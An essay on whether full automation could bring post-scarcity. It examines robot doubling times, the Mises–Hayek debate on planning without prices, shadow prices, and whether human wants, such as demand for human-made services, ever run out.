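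Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also suggest, in *The Industrial Explosion*, that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. Binder gets four to eight months in a later part of his series, where he lets firms change their methods to suit cheap robot labour. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. At that pace, the ten doublings that would bring Musk's castle within reach would take sixty years, compared with ten years at one doubling a year.

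Some of Binder's supporting figures are optimistic. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. That holds for the first robots, but a billion of them would drive the price of an hour's work far below $30. His doubling times don't depend on that wage because they are based on the physical inputs each industry needs.

Bottlenecks are a more serious worry. An economy cannot keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry can reproduce itself, and Binder finds that energy is the slowest with current technology. If power stations and everything that goes into them took two years to reproduce themselves, growth could not stay above 50 per cent a year. Readers of Binder's series added that his solar estimate allowed only four hours of battery storage, which he agreed was too little. Another reader thought that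 advanced chips might limit growth because they have long lead times and need very complex factories. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required, but admitted that he had not studied them in detail. An inexpensive industry can still take years to expand, so cost is a poor guide to where bottlenecks will occur.

People might also remain necessary for a few tasks. Binder replies that if humans had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task and output could still grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining task. Even so, the possibility of a twentyfold rise weakens the objection that anything short of complete automation changes little.

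Plenty would still take years to arrive, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity output would take about four years to double. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which he thinks possible within about a decade of full automation, depending on who controls the machines. That would be practical post-scarcity on a generous definition, reached by the method Böhm-Bawerk described.

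To grow at full speed, the economy would also have to produce a very different mix of things. In Binder's tables, machinery rises from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, construction from 5 to 20 per cent, and basic metals from under 1 per cent to nearly 7. In his model of how the US might get there, a planner knows what every industry needs and allocates output accordingly. A real economy has no such planner and would need another way to allocate output.

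## Whether an automated economy could do without prices

The planner in Binder's model has an easy job, because his only aim is to make the economy grow quickly. Fresco's planners would have to serve billions of people who want different things, and they would have no prices to help them. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises argued that planners in this position could not use resources sensibly. His main argument doesn't depend on people being lazy or selfish, so replacing workers with robots would not answer it.

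### Mises's argument

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, assumed for the sake of argument that the planners know exactly which consumer goods people most need. In his account, the state could give everyone the same coupons for food, lodging and clothes, and people could swap what they didn't want. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, the planners could adjust production accordingly. They could even let people use money for these swaps. His argument therefore doesn't rule out giving everyone the essentials free of charge.

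Mises saw a difficulty with capital goods and raw materials. In a socialist economy the community owns all of them and nobody trades them, so they have no prices. The planners can easily see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but he argued that they could not tell which method of producing the wine wastes least.

Suppose engineers offer two designs for a water-treatment plant, and both would work equally well:

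| Design | Steel | Copper | Cost in tons of steel if copper is worth 2 of steel | Cost if copper is worth 5 of steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 tons | 50 tons | 500 | 650 |
| B | 300 tons | 80 tons | 460 | 700 |

If one design used less of both metals, the engineers could choose it without prices. Neither does, so the better choice depends on how much steel a ton of copper is worth. That depends on what everyone else could do with the steel and copper, which the engineers cannot learn from the blueprints. A real plant has thousands of inputs, and there are several ways to make most of them, too.

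Mises's own example was a railway, which would make some goods cheaper to move but would take labour, iron, coal and machines to build. Planners cannot subtract tons of coal from hours of work unless they first express both in a common unit.

Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, set out Mises's argument in three steps. Without private ownership of the means of production, there is no market for them. Without a market, there are no prices that reflect how scarce each one is. Without such prices, nobody can calculate rationally. Peter Joseph denies the last step because he thinks computers can compare resources without prices. Many socialist economists accept that planners need prices but deny that the prices have to come from trade between private owners.

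Mises allowed some exceptions. A father who runs a small farm can judge its production without prices because he can see all of it. An economy in which nothing changed could keep repeating last year's decisions. A state railway in a market economy can also calculate, because it can use the market prices of coal and steel. For the same reason, Mises would have rejected the argument, made by some socialists, that Amazon and Walmart prove large-scale planning works. Managers at these companies move goods between warehouses by giving orders, but the goods, lorries and fuel all have market prices.

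While Mises was writing, Russia was running the closest thing to a trial of a moneyless industrial economy. By 1920 the Bolsheviks were providing rations and many public services free, and some welcomed the collapse of the currency. In 1921 Russia's large-scale industry produced about a fifth of what it had in 1913, and Lenin brought markets back. Civil war and blockade did much of the damage, so the episode is weak evidence for Mises's argument.

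Later Soviet planners kept money and set prices themselves. Their economy lasted more than sixty years and built a great deal of heavy industry, which is hard to reconcile with Mises's claim that a socialist state could have no economy at all. The Soviet record supports a milder version of his argument, that bad prices cause a lot of waste. Boettke and colleagues quote Robert Heilbroner, a leading American socialist, who conceded in 1990 that Soviet pricing had caused "grotesque misallocations of effort" and that Mises had been right.

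### Joseph's scarcity score

In *Venus Needs Some Austrians*, the American economist Robert Murphy (2010) applies the argument to Fresco's plan. He agrees that the world could become so productive that a casual observer might call it "post-scarcity", and that the right institutions could quickly end the worst poverty. But he objects to abolishing money, because people need it to compare the uses of resources, and he concludes that the way to abundance is universal respect for property rights. That conclusion goes further than his argument. For example, the British economist Geoffrey Hodgson, whom Boettke and colleagues discuss, accepts the case against central planning but still wants an active state.

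Murphy was writing about Fresco, three years before Joseph gave his Berlin lecture on economic calculation. In *Vienna vs. Venus* (2017), his note on a later debate with a supporter of the resource-based economy, Murphy admitted that he hadn't listened to the lecture. It is worth considering because Joseph tries to explain what would replace prices.

Joseph rejects the label "central planning". In his proposal, the public would submit and improve designs online, and open-source software would check each design for durability, ease of repair, recycling and automation. The software would also draw on a worldwide inventory of resources, in which each material has a scarcity score from 1 to 100, with 1 the most scarce relative to the current rate of use. At 50, people are using the material exactly as fast as nature replaces it, and any lower score triggers a search for substitutes.

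To compare materials, Joseph would sort them into groups with similar uses and score how well each performs. If copper fell below 50, the software would compare the scarcity and conductivity of other metals that conduct electricity and suggest a replacement to the designer. He would measure the work in each product by counting its production stages. A chair that a machine moulds from plastic in one step would have a lower "labour complexity" than a chair assembled from several materials.

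Suppose copper scores 40. The planners know people are using it too fast, but hospitals want it for scanners, factories want it for motors, and grid operators want it for power lines. The score is 40 for all three, so it doesn't help the planners decide which should use less.

The search for substitutes helps a little. Aluminium conducts electricity about 60 per cent as well as copper of the same thickness and weighs less than a third as much. Grid companies therefore use it for overhead power lines, but it is a poor choice for a compact motor. Joseph could allow for this by scoring metals separately for each purpose. But smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the switch saves copper but uses electricity. Copper and electricity are not in the same group, and Joseph gives no way to compare them. The two designs for the water plant raise the same problem,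 since steel is not a substitute for copper in a wire.

The dividing line at 50 also makes sense for a resource that grows back, such as timber, but not for copper. Unless recycling met all demand, copper would score below 50 for as long as anyone mined it, however much was left. The alarm would have sounded throughout the twentieth century, even though an hour's pay came to buy several times as much copper over that period.

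Counting stages is no better as a measure of cost. A chair that spends three minutes in one press counts as simpler than a chair that spends ten seconds in each of six machines, but it takes three times as much machine time.

Joseph's score would still be useful as a warning. It would have given warning about the Newfoundland cod long before 1992, whereas the price of fish did not stop the trawlers. Mises himself admitted that calculation in money leaves out anything people don't trade, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. Governments already use physical limits, such as fishing quotas, to prevent this kind of damage. But a quota limits only the total catch, and someone still has to decide who catches the fish.

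### A small plan and its prices

A planner can do much better with mathematics. Suppose an automated economy makes only scanners and motors. Each batch of scanners takes 1 ton of copper and 2 machine-hours, and each batch of motors takes 1 ton and 1 hour. There are 100 tons of copper and 150 machine-hours. The planner decides that a batch of scanners is worth 3 points and a batch of motors 2. With x batches of scanners and y batches of motors, the problem is:

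$$\text{maximise } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 100, \quad 2x + y \le 150$$

If the planner makes only scanners, the machine-hours run out at 75 batches, worth 225 points, and 25 tons of copper are left over. If the planner makes only motors, the copper runs out at 100 batches, worth 200 points. The best plan, 50 batches of each, uses up both resources and is worth 250 points.

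One more ton of copper would let the planner make 49 batches of scanners and 52 of motors, worth 251 points. The extra ton adds 1 point, so copper's shadow price is 1. One more machine-hour would allow 51 batches of scanners and 49 of motors, also worth 251, so the shadow price of a machine-hour is 1 too.

A planner can use these numbers for the calculations that Mises thought required market prices. At the shadow prices, a batch of scanners takes inputs worth 1 + 2 = 3 points and a batch of motors takes inputs worth 1 + 1 = 2, exactly what each batch is worth. If somebody proposes pumps that take 2 tons of copper and 1 machine-hour per batch, the inputs are worth 3 points, so the pumps are worth making only if the planner values a batch at more than 3. The designer can work this out without knowing anything about scanners or motors.

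The shadow prices change when supplies or wants do:

| Points for scanners and motors | Copper available | Best plan | Shadow price of copper | Shadow price of a machine-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 100 tons | 50 scanners, 50 motors | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 160 tons | 150 motors | 0 | 2 |
| 5 and 2 | 100 tons | 75 scanners | 0 | 2.5 |

In the second row, copper has become a free good, since another ton would add nothing. Its abundance has doubled the value of machine time, which is now the only thing limiting production.

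The third row shows why a score like Joseph's cannot work. The mines, machines and designs are the same as in the first row, yet copper goes from scarce to free because the planner values scanners more highly. No study of copper could have revealed this. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who had worked with Mises, argued more generally that even a single mind with all the facts would need a number for each scarce resource, one that "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing." The number reflects all the uses of the resource and of everything that could replace it.

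The planner therefore still has prices after abolishing money. They differ from market prices in that nobody has to pay them and nobody earns an income from them. Fresco's city could have free shops and no wages, and still use these prices to run its factories. The mathematics doesn't rule out a world without money, but it gives strong reason to doubt Joseph's hope of managing scarce resources without anything like prices.

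The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out this method in 1939, after a plywood enterprise asked him how to divide work among its machines. Soviet officials distrusted his valuations for years, partly because the valuations looked like market prices and assigned value to scarce land and equipment, while Marxist theory held that value comes from labour.

The example does not explain where the planner got the values of 3 points for scanners and 2 for motors, which the calculation requires but cannot supply.

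### Whether a computer could do it for a whole economy

A real plan would involve millions of goods instead of two. In the 1930s Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that nobody could solve that many equations in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board wouldn't have to solve them. The government could own industry, and the board could announce a price for each good and correct it by trial and error.

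Suppose the board has 60 tons of copper to share out and starts with a price of 2. Factories ask for 80 tons, so the board raises the price to 5. They then ask for only 50, so the board lowers the price to 4, and they ask for exactly 60. Heilbroner, in the article that Boettke and colleagues quote, described a simpler version in which the board just watches its warehouses, lowering the price of anything that piles up and raising the price of anything that runs low.

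For decades most economists thought Lange had won. His method answers Mises's claim that prices for capital goods require private owners, at least for a material like copper that factories order every week. It works less well for a turbine built to order, since there is no stock to watch. Lange also kept prices and consumer choice, so his success would not have helped anyone who wanted to abolish prices.

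In an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in under a second. He described the market as an old-fashioned computer that works slowly, through booms and slumps that harm people. He admitted that some problems might be too large for any computer, and saw no reason to replace the shops where people in socialist countries already bought consumer goods. But for long-term investment, he thought planners should use computers to calculate future shadow prices, which the market could never provide. Current prices reflect current conditions, which a big investment will change.

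He was right about computing speed, though a few decades too early. The textbook way of solving *n* equations takes about *n*³ steps. For an economy with 10 million goods, that is 10²¹ steps, which would take about 17 minutes on the fastest supercomputers, which can now do a billion billion calculations a second. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* gives a much faster method for balancing a plan. Its running time grows in proportion to N log N, where N measures the complexity of the economy. If N is 10 million, N log N is only about 230 million, which is trivial for a laptop. A full plan would also have to cover different places and future years, which would multiply the work, but computing power no longer looks like the obstacle.

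Murphy has also argued that planning is mathematically impossible, using Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are too large to list. Cottrell, Cockshott and Michaelson challenge both his mathematics and his economics in *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?*. Their argument is stronger, since a real economy makes a finite number of goods and markets don't put a price on every imaginable good either.

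Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, also try to do without market prices for capital goods altogether. They would measure each product by the total labour needed to make it, including the labour in its materials, and let consumers' choices guide what to produce. Mises had already criticised this idea with an example of two goods that each take 10 hours of labour, made from a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract. The first good uses 2 units of the material and 8 hours of further work, and the second uses 1 unit and 9 hours. Measured by labour time the two goods are equal, although the first uses twice as much of a material that nature supplies in limited amounts.

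In an economy where people do most of the work, labour time might still be a tolerable approximation of cost. Under full automation it would be useless, because every product would require no labour, so planners would record the same cost for a pencil and a power station.

Cottrell and Cockshott also question Mises's assumption that comparing complicated plans requires a common unit. They point to the butterfly, which chooses without arithmetic among wing movements that use different amounts of energy and have different chances of reaching nectar. They think that networks modelled on nerve cells might plan an economy in the same way. Neural networks have become far more capable since they wrote in 1993, but the way these networks learn supports Mises on this point. Engineers train a network to minimise a single number. At each step, the computer calculates how much a small change in each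 of the network's millions of settings would change that number. These effects are the same kind of quantity as shadow prices. Cockshott's own planning method also minimises a single number, which measures how far the plan falls short of its targets.

### Where the figures come from

In his 1945 article, Hayek raised a stronger objection to planning than the number of equations: nobody ever has all the facts about resources, methods and preferences. He argued that these facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about particular places and moments. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek agreed that if someone did have all the facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic.

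He thought that much of this knowledge could not reach a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways. Those differences may determine whether a particular factory can use a particular batch of steel. Binder's industry tables, for example, are excellent for estimating how fast factories might multiply, but they are too coarse for deciding where to send a particular lorry on a given day.

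Prices let people cooperate without collecting all the facts in one place. In Hayek's best-known example, the price of tin rises because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the added demand raises the prices of those substitutes too. Hardly any of these manufacturers need to know why the price of tin rose.

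In *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), the economist Don Lavoie used this argument to reject the verdict that Lange had won. In his view, Mises and Hayek had doubted that anyone could write down the equations, and Lange had shown only how to solve them. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that Lavoie dismisses computers too quickly. This seems right, because computer networks can collect data as well as solve equations. For example, a warehouse system that tracks every pallet makes some of Hayek's local knowledge available to anyone with access to the system.

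Sensors can count what exists, but planners also need to know what people would rather have. If scanners are free to hospitals and planners ask each hospital how many it needs, every hospital has a reason to exaggerate. Having to give up something else to get a scanner would give a hospital a reason to think harder about how many it needs.

Until 2005, Feeding America, a charity that supplies food banks across the United States, allocated donated food without prices. Its headquarters offered each lorry-load to whichever food bank was next in line and counted a pound of potatoes as equal to a pound of cereal. It sometimes offered potatoes to Idaho, which grows more of them than any other state. The charity then gave each food bank an allowance of "shares", an internal currency, to bid for loads, with larger allowances for food banks that served more poor people. One food-bank director had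 opposed the change, saying he was a socialist and did not believe in markets. Cereal now costs many times as many shares per pound as fresh vegetables.

The charity had no owners seeking profit and allocated spending power by need, yet it did better with prices than without them. This suggests that people who want to share things fairly have their own reasons to use prices. The case does not settle whether planners could value a steelworks, because it concerns consumer goods, for which Mises agreed that a socialist state could have prices.

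### What AI changes

AI could help planners calculate, collect facts and guess what people want. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that Hayek's argument should be re-examined in light of powerful AI. They point out that AI can let firms record and transfer know-how that once existed only in a worker's head, and can help a head office interpret far more information. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence they consider largely consistent with this, but also describe conditions that would still favour leaving decisions to people on the spot.

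This is evidence against the strongest reading of Hayek, that local knowledge can never be transferred. It is weaker evidence for planning a whole economy, since a large firm can check its decisions against market prices and may go bankrupt if it gets them wrong. In *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (Khaleej Times, 2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that if Hayek was right, not even an all-powerful language model could handle truly dispersed knowledge. But he questioned whether markets would keep information dispersed once a few large companies controlled the AI.

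AI might do best at predicting what individuals will choose. A system with years of data on a household may predict which breakfast cereal will run out on Thursday, and could order more without anyone looking at a price. But such predictions are of limited use in planning because they are based on choices people made when things had prices. If everything in the shop became free, people would choose differently, and the old data would be a poor guide to what they would give up for a larger flat or a faster train.

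No amount of data can determine how much one person's wants should count against another's, either. In a market, that depends on how much money each person has. In the small plan, it was built into the 3 and the 2. An AI might estimate how many lives the scanners would save and how many hours of work the motors would spare, but somebody would still have to decide how many hours a life is worth.

New methods of production are a different problem. The plan for scanners and motors listed only known methods, so it would not have included the lamp entrepreneur's press. Followers of Mises and Hayek regard finding such methods as the main job of competition. AI now does a growing share of research, so a planning system could look for new methods itself. But it would often have several promising ideas and only enough copper to test one, and it could not predict from the shadow prices of existing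 goods which idea would work. It could back several rival teams, as investors do in a market. Nobody has tried this for a whole economy, so the question is open.

Full automation would help planners more with getting honest reports from factories. Soviet factory managers hid their spare capacity so that planners would set them easy targets. Automating a factory would remove this incentive unless the people in charge of it still benefited from easy targets. The people running the planning system would also have their own interests, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

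### More than one number

AI may also change the form prices take. In *Economics in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 column for the Japanese research institute RIETI, Ikeuchi imagines a society in which machines produce everything and do much of the government's work. He expects land, good locations, energy and rare metals to stay scarce, so markets and prices would still be needed. But a price combines many facts into one number because people can't keep track of them all. AI agents that shop for people could handle separate signals for quality, delivery time, congestion, environmental damage and reliability.

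Ikeuchi cites a 2025 book by the economist Yusuke Narita, *Capitalism of the 22nd Century*, whose Japanese subtitle predicts that money will eventually die out. According to Ikeuchi, Narita expects a wider range of standards to help coordinate the economy as the roles of money and prices change.

Richer signals would be an improvement. A shopper who cares about noise could have an agent that checks every washing machine for it, and a factory could avoid a supplier that is cheap but often late. But somebody still has to weigh the signals to make a choice. Suppose one steel supplier can deliver tomorrow and another can deliver next week and emit a ton less carbon dioxide. An agent that picks the second has decided that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide is worth at least a week's delay, which is a price measured in time instead of money.

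If a society limits its total carbon dioxide emissions, the agents also cannot each choose their own exchange rate, because their choices might add up to more than the limit. They need a common rate that rises until total emissions fit within the limit, as the price of copper did in Lange's example. So agents could use many signals for matters that concern only their own users, but they would still need something like an ordinary price for anything other people might also want.

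Ikeuchi also suggests that people who no longer earn wages would express their preferences through a basic income. The automated economy would then resemble Feeding America's system, with an allowance for everyone and prices for whatever is scarce. People might never handle money, because their agents would do the buying, and the agents might not keep accounts for cheap goods. This economy would still have prices, even though it could look very much like the world Musk describes.

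Shadow prices would disappear only if the limits on resources stopped mattering. Suppose that in the small plan people wanted no more than 40 batches of scanners and 50 of motors in total. Making them all would take 90 of the 100 tons of copper and 130 of the 150 machine-hours. Both shadow prices would then be zero, and the planner could stop keeping track of copper and machine time, even though supplies had not grown.

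## Whether human wants run out

In the last version of the small plan, copper and machine time became free because people wanted only 90 batches of goods. If their wants had grown as fast as output, both resources would have stayed scarce however many mines and machines the planner added. So growth can end scarcity only if wants have a limit, or at least grow more slowly than output.

In economics, satiation is the point at which a person wants no more of a good, even if it is free. People clearly reach it for single goods, since hardly anyone wants a fifth litre of milk with breakfast. It is much less clear that they could reach it for all goods at once, because someone who has enough milk may still want a piano.

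### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes argued that the Depression was distracting people from a long rise in living standards. He predicted that in a hundred years, the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. If these countries avoided major wars and large increases in population, they would have solved the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or be close to solving it.

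Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because meeting those needs would put them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs may have no limit, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought absolute needs might soon be met, in the sense that people would prefer to spend their remaining energy on something other than earning. He expected them to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most people would be restless with no work at all.

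He predicted output correctly but not working hours. The British figures below come from Crafts's *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), the American ones from Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015), and the Swiss ones from the think tank Avenir Suisse.

| Country | Output or income per person | Weekly hours around 1930 | Weekly hours recently |
|---|---|---|---|
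| Britain (hours for men) | 5 times the 1931 level by 2011 | 48 | 35 |
| United States | On course for 8 times the 1929 level by 2029 | 47 | 39 |
| Switzerland | 6 times the 1930 level | 47 | 35 |

The recent British and Swiss hours allow for holidays and the American ones do not, but none of them is close to fifteen.

Crafts thinks Keynes's prediction looks better if one counts retirement. A British man of 20 could expect to spend 38.5 per cent of his remaining waking hours in paid work in 1931, and 22.8 per cent in 2011. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework rose by 58 per cent, probably more than Keynes would have predicted. Crafts adds that people who expect a long retirement have to save for it, which is a reason to work longer hours beforehand. But about three-quarters of the extra retirement came from longer lives, which means much of the gain isn't evidence that people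 chose free time over goods.

Friedman argues that, because of inequality, most Americans never became rich enough to test Keynes's forecast. The American working week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to just under 39 in 1970, and then stopped shrinking. At about the same time, growth in the typical family's income slowed, from 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973 to 0.3 per cent a year between 1973 and 2012.

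The timing fits, but the people whose incomes did grow should then have cut their hours the most, and they didn't. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman, quoted in the Irish Times (2025), says the poor used to work more than the rich but now work less. Crafts found a similar change in Britain, where highly educated men now spend slightly longer in paid work than men with little education.

Long hours don't prove that wants are endless. A higher wage makes people richer, which is a reason to work less, but it also means they give up more pay for each hour they take off. Work has also become more pleasant. Friedman notes that more than a third of American workers are now professionals or managers, up from less than a twentieth in 1870.

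A lottery is a cleaner test because a prize makes people richer without changing their hourly pay. In 2017 the economist David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by about 1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned about $1,000 a year less. The winners mostly kept working, even though Swedes were already several times richer than their grandparents had been in 1930.

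### Wanting little

Robbins accepted that creatures with modest enough aims would face no scarcity. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that some human societies had come close to this condition. In "The Original Affluent Society", an essay in his 1972 book *Stone Age Economics*, he wrote that people can satisfy their wants by producing much or by desiring little, and that hunter-gatherers desired little.

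Sahlins's best-known evidence came from the anthropologist Richard Lee, who spent four weeks in 1964 recording how a group of !Kung people in the Kalahari used their time. Adults spent about fifteen hours a week getting food, the same as the workweek Keynes had forecast for 2030, and Lee calculated that they ate slightly more than they needed. Sahlins pointed out that people who carry everything they own from camp to camp have good reason not to want much.

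Lee later added the time the !Kung spent making tools, cooking and doing other chores, which brought the total to more than 40 hours a week. A bigger problem for Sahlins is that about a fifth of !Kung babies died in their first year, though their parents wanted them to live. People who have never heard of antibiotics cannot ask for them, but that does not mean they have enough.

Sahlins's claim that wants depend on how people live is easier to defend. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith took this further in *The Affluent Society* (1958), arguing that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, both through advertising and because people copy their neighbours. If so, output may never catch up with wants, and meeting the newest ones may do people little good. Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the desire for music and novels, and that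 this doesn't make those wants unimportant.

Hayek's reply is convincing about the value of learned wants, but Galbraith's argument still bears on post-scarcity because a society could narrow the gap between wants and output by discouraging some wants. Peter Joseph hopes for something like this when he says that wants change with culture. Restricting advertising would probably not be enough, since Soviet citizens saw very little of it and still paid black-market prices for jeans.

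### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The British economist Fred Hirsch took up Keynes's relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He called goods "positional" if people value them for a rank or place that others cannot also have. Suppose a town has 1,000 families but room for only 100 houses overlooking its lake. If every family's income doubles, they can all bid twice as much for those houses, and builders can make the houses bigger, but 900 families will still go without the view.

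Hirsch thought education was partly like this, and he compared job applicants to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. When more people earn degrees, employers can ask for higher ones, so applicants have to study longer to get the same jobs.

Keynes treated people who keep chasing wealth as a harmless minority whom the rest could stop admiring. Hirsch's examples show why the rest might not be free to ignore them. A family content with its income can still lose its place near a good school to a family that works longer hours.

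No amount of production can put everyone in the top tenth of a contest, but a society can have more contests. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that people are less likely to feel inferior if they measure themselves by many standards. A town with a choir, a chess club and a football league has more winners than a town where only money counts. Education is also only partly a competition for rank, because it teaches people useful things.

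### Goods that need a human maker

In April 2026 Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argued in *What will be scarce?* that automation will change what people want. He accepts that people may tire of goods that machines make cheaply, but expects them to spend more on goods and services valued partly for the person who provides them. He calls this the relational sector, which includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and handmade things. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried running its cafes with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

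His historical argument starts with farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Americans eat at least as much as before, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved first into factories and then into services. Economists call such shifts structural change. Part of the cause is a price effect, in which people adjust their spending as some goods become cheaper relative to others. The rest is an income effect, in which people want a different mix of goods as they get richer, even if prices stay the same.

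Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used data from 39 countries to separate the two. Income effects accounted for over 73 per cent of the shifts in employment that their model predicted within countries. (Imas gives the figure as over 75 per cent.) They also used American household budgets to estimate what happens when a household's total spending rises by 10 per cent and prices stay the same:

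| Type of good | Rise in spending on it |
|---|---|
| Food and other farm products | 3.7% |
| Manufactured goods | 8.3% |
| Services | 12.0% |

The pattern was much the same for households above and below the middle income. This is good evidence that people's demand for food partly levels off as they get richer, and that their appetite for services doesn't fade at the incomes Americans have today. The split between price and income effects is less certain, because an earlier study by Timo Boppart found them about equally important. "Services" also includes phone contracts and bank charges, so spending more on services doesn't necessarily mean spending more on human company.

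Imas also needs a reason to think that people won't eventually have their fill of human services, and the reason he gives is rivalry. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) propose that people want a thing more when others want it and cannot have it. In one experiment, participants stated the most they would pay for a T-shirt. When the experimenter announced that some people, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it, the others offered nearly 50 per cent more. In a later experiment with an art print, the median offer also rose by about half. Imas writes in his essay that offers "roughly doubled", which is more than the published paper reports for either experiment.

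In an auction for a shirt, four bidders who knew that two others had been barred at random bid nearly 60 per cent more than six bidders who were all free to compete. Exclusion made little difference when the bidders knew that the people left out wanted the shirt less than they did. This suggests that they valued the shirt because other people wanted it, and not just because it was rare. The stakes were small, though, as participants could bid no more than the $15 they had just earned in another study, according to Chicago Booth.

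A factory could exploit the same rivalry by making only a hundred copies of a watch, so these experiments don't show that people will prefer human makers. Imas's evidence for that comes from newer work with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers assume AI could easily remake anything it makes. In June he told Patel that the number of copies had made no difference to the price of the AI print, which doesn't match the 21 per cent.

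In either version, the human print gained more from being unique. But the experiment covered only one product, and buyers' attitudes to AI art may change. The experiment also can't show what share of income people would spend on such things if they were ten times richer.

### Horses, yogurt and smartphones

Phil Trammell, who studies how much of each supply chain is automated, doubts that spending will move towards human services in the long run. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, where people produce horses, cheese and yurts, and a few sing for a living. The economist predicts that people will eventually spend nearly all their income on songs, because they will get better at producing horses and cheese until they have all they want, while a song will always take a singer just as long.

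A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on songs. All arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of the American economy. The economist was right that people would have their fill of horses and yogurt, but could not foresee cars and smartphones. Trammell adds the yogurt when he tells the story to Patel.

Only some new products raise the limit on how well off people can be and give them a reason to want more income after they have enough of everything older. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell gives the example of a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which offers nothing that two ordinary loaves don't. A smartphone does raise the limit, because it does things that no number of horses can do.

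Trammell also objects to Imas's use of today's rich as a guide to the future. Imas points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell replies in a comment on Imas's essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, yet ordinary people did not copy their budgets as they grew richer. A medieval lord with forty times the average income kept servants and minstrels, but an American with a similar income today is more likely to own a car and stream music.

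Even a free concert by human musicians takes up an evening. As machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending that evening there, and they may stop wanting to go at any price. Trammell admits that demand for some human activities may last, since people already pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play it much better.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Machines might do nearly all of a doctor's work, and patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But until recently no machine could do most of those jobs, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would insist on a human if they had a choice.

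Rivalry doesn't have to favour human makers either. Trammell includes weapons, legal services and marketing among what he calls contest goods, which people value for having more than the other side. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, they may gain nothing, but it would be risky for either to stop. Relative needs could therefore absorb machine output for a very long time. Trammell and Imas disagree about what people will want, but neither expects human wants to run out.

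### Satiation against variety

A small model, adapted from one of Trammell's, shows how the two forces compete. Suppose machines make N kinds of goods, and people divide their total consumption of machine-made goods, K, evenly among them. Each kind gives more satisfaction as its quantity rises, but never more than 1 unit. Human services, L, are one more kind of good, and their quantity stays at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow. Total satisfaction is:

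$$U = N\left(1 - e^{-K/N}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-L}\right)$$

A good's market price is proportional to the satisfaction people get from one more unit of it. Spending on machine-made goods is therefore proportional to K times e^(–K/N), and spending on human services to L times e^(–L).

| Machine output (K) | Kinds of machine-made goods (N) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
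| 50 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

If output grows tenfold and nobody invents new kinds of goods, the Mongolian economist's forecast comes true. If the number of kinds triples over the same period, human services keep their original share of people's budgets. If the number of kinds grows tenfold, that share falls almost to zero. Holding the share steady gets harder as output rises, because the next tenfold increase in output would require almost six times as many kinds of goods, rather than three.

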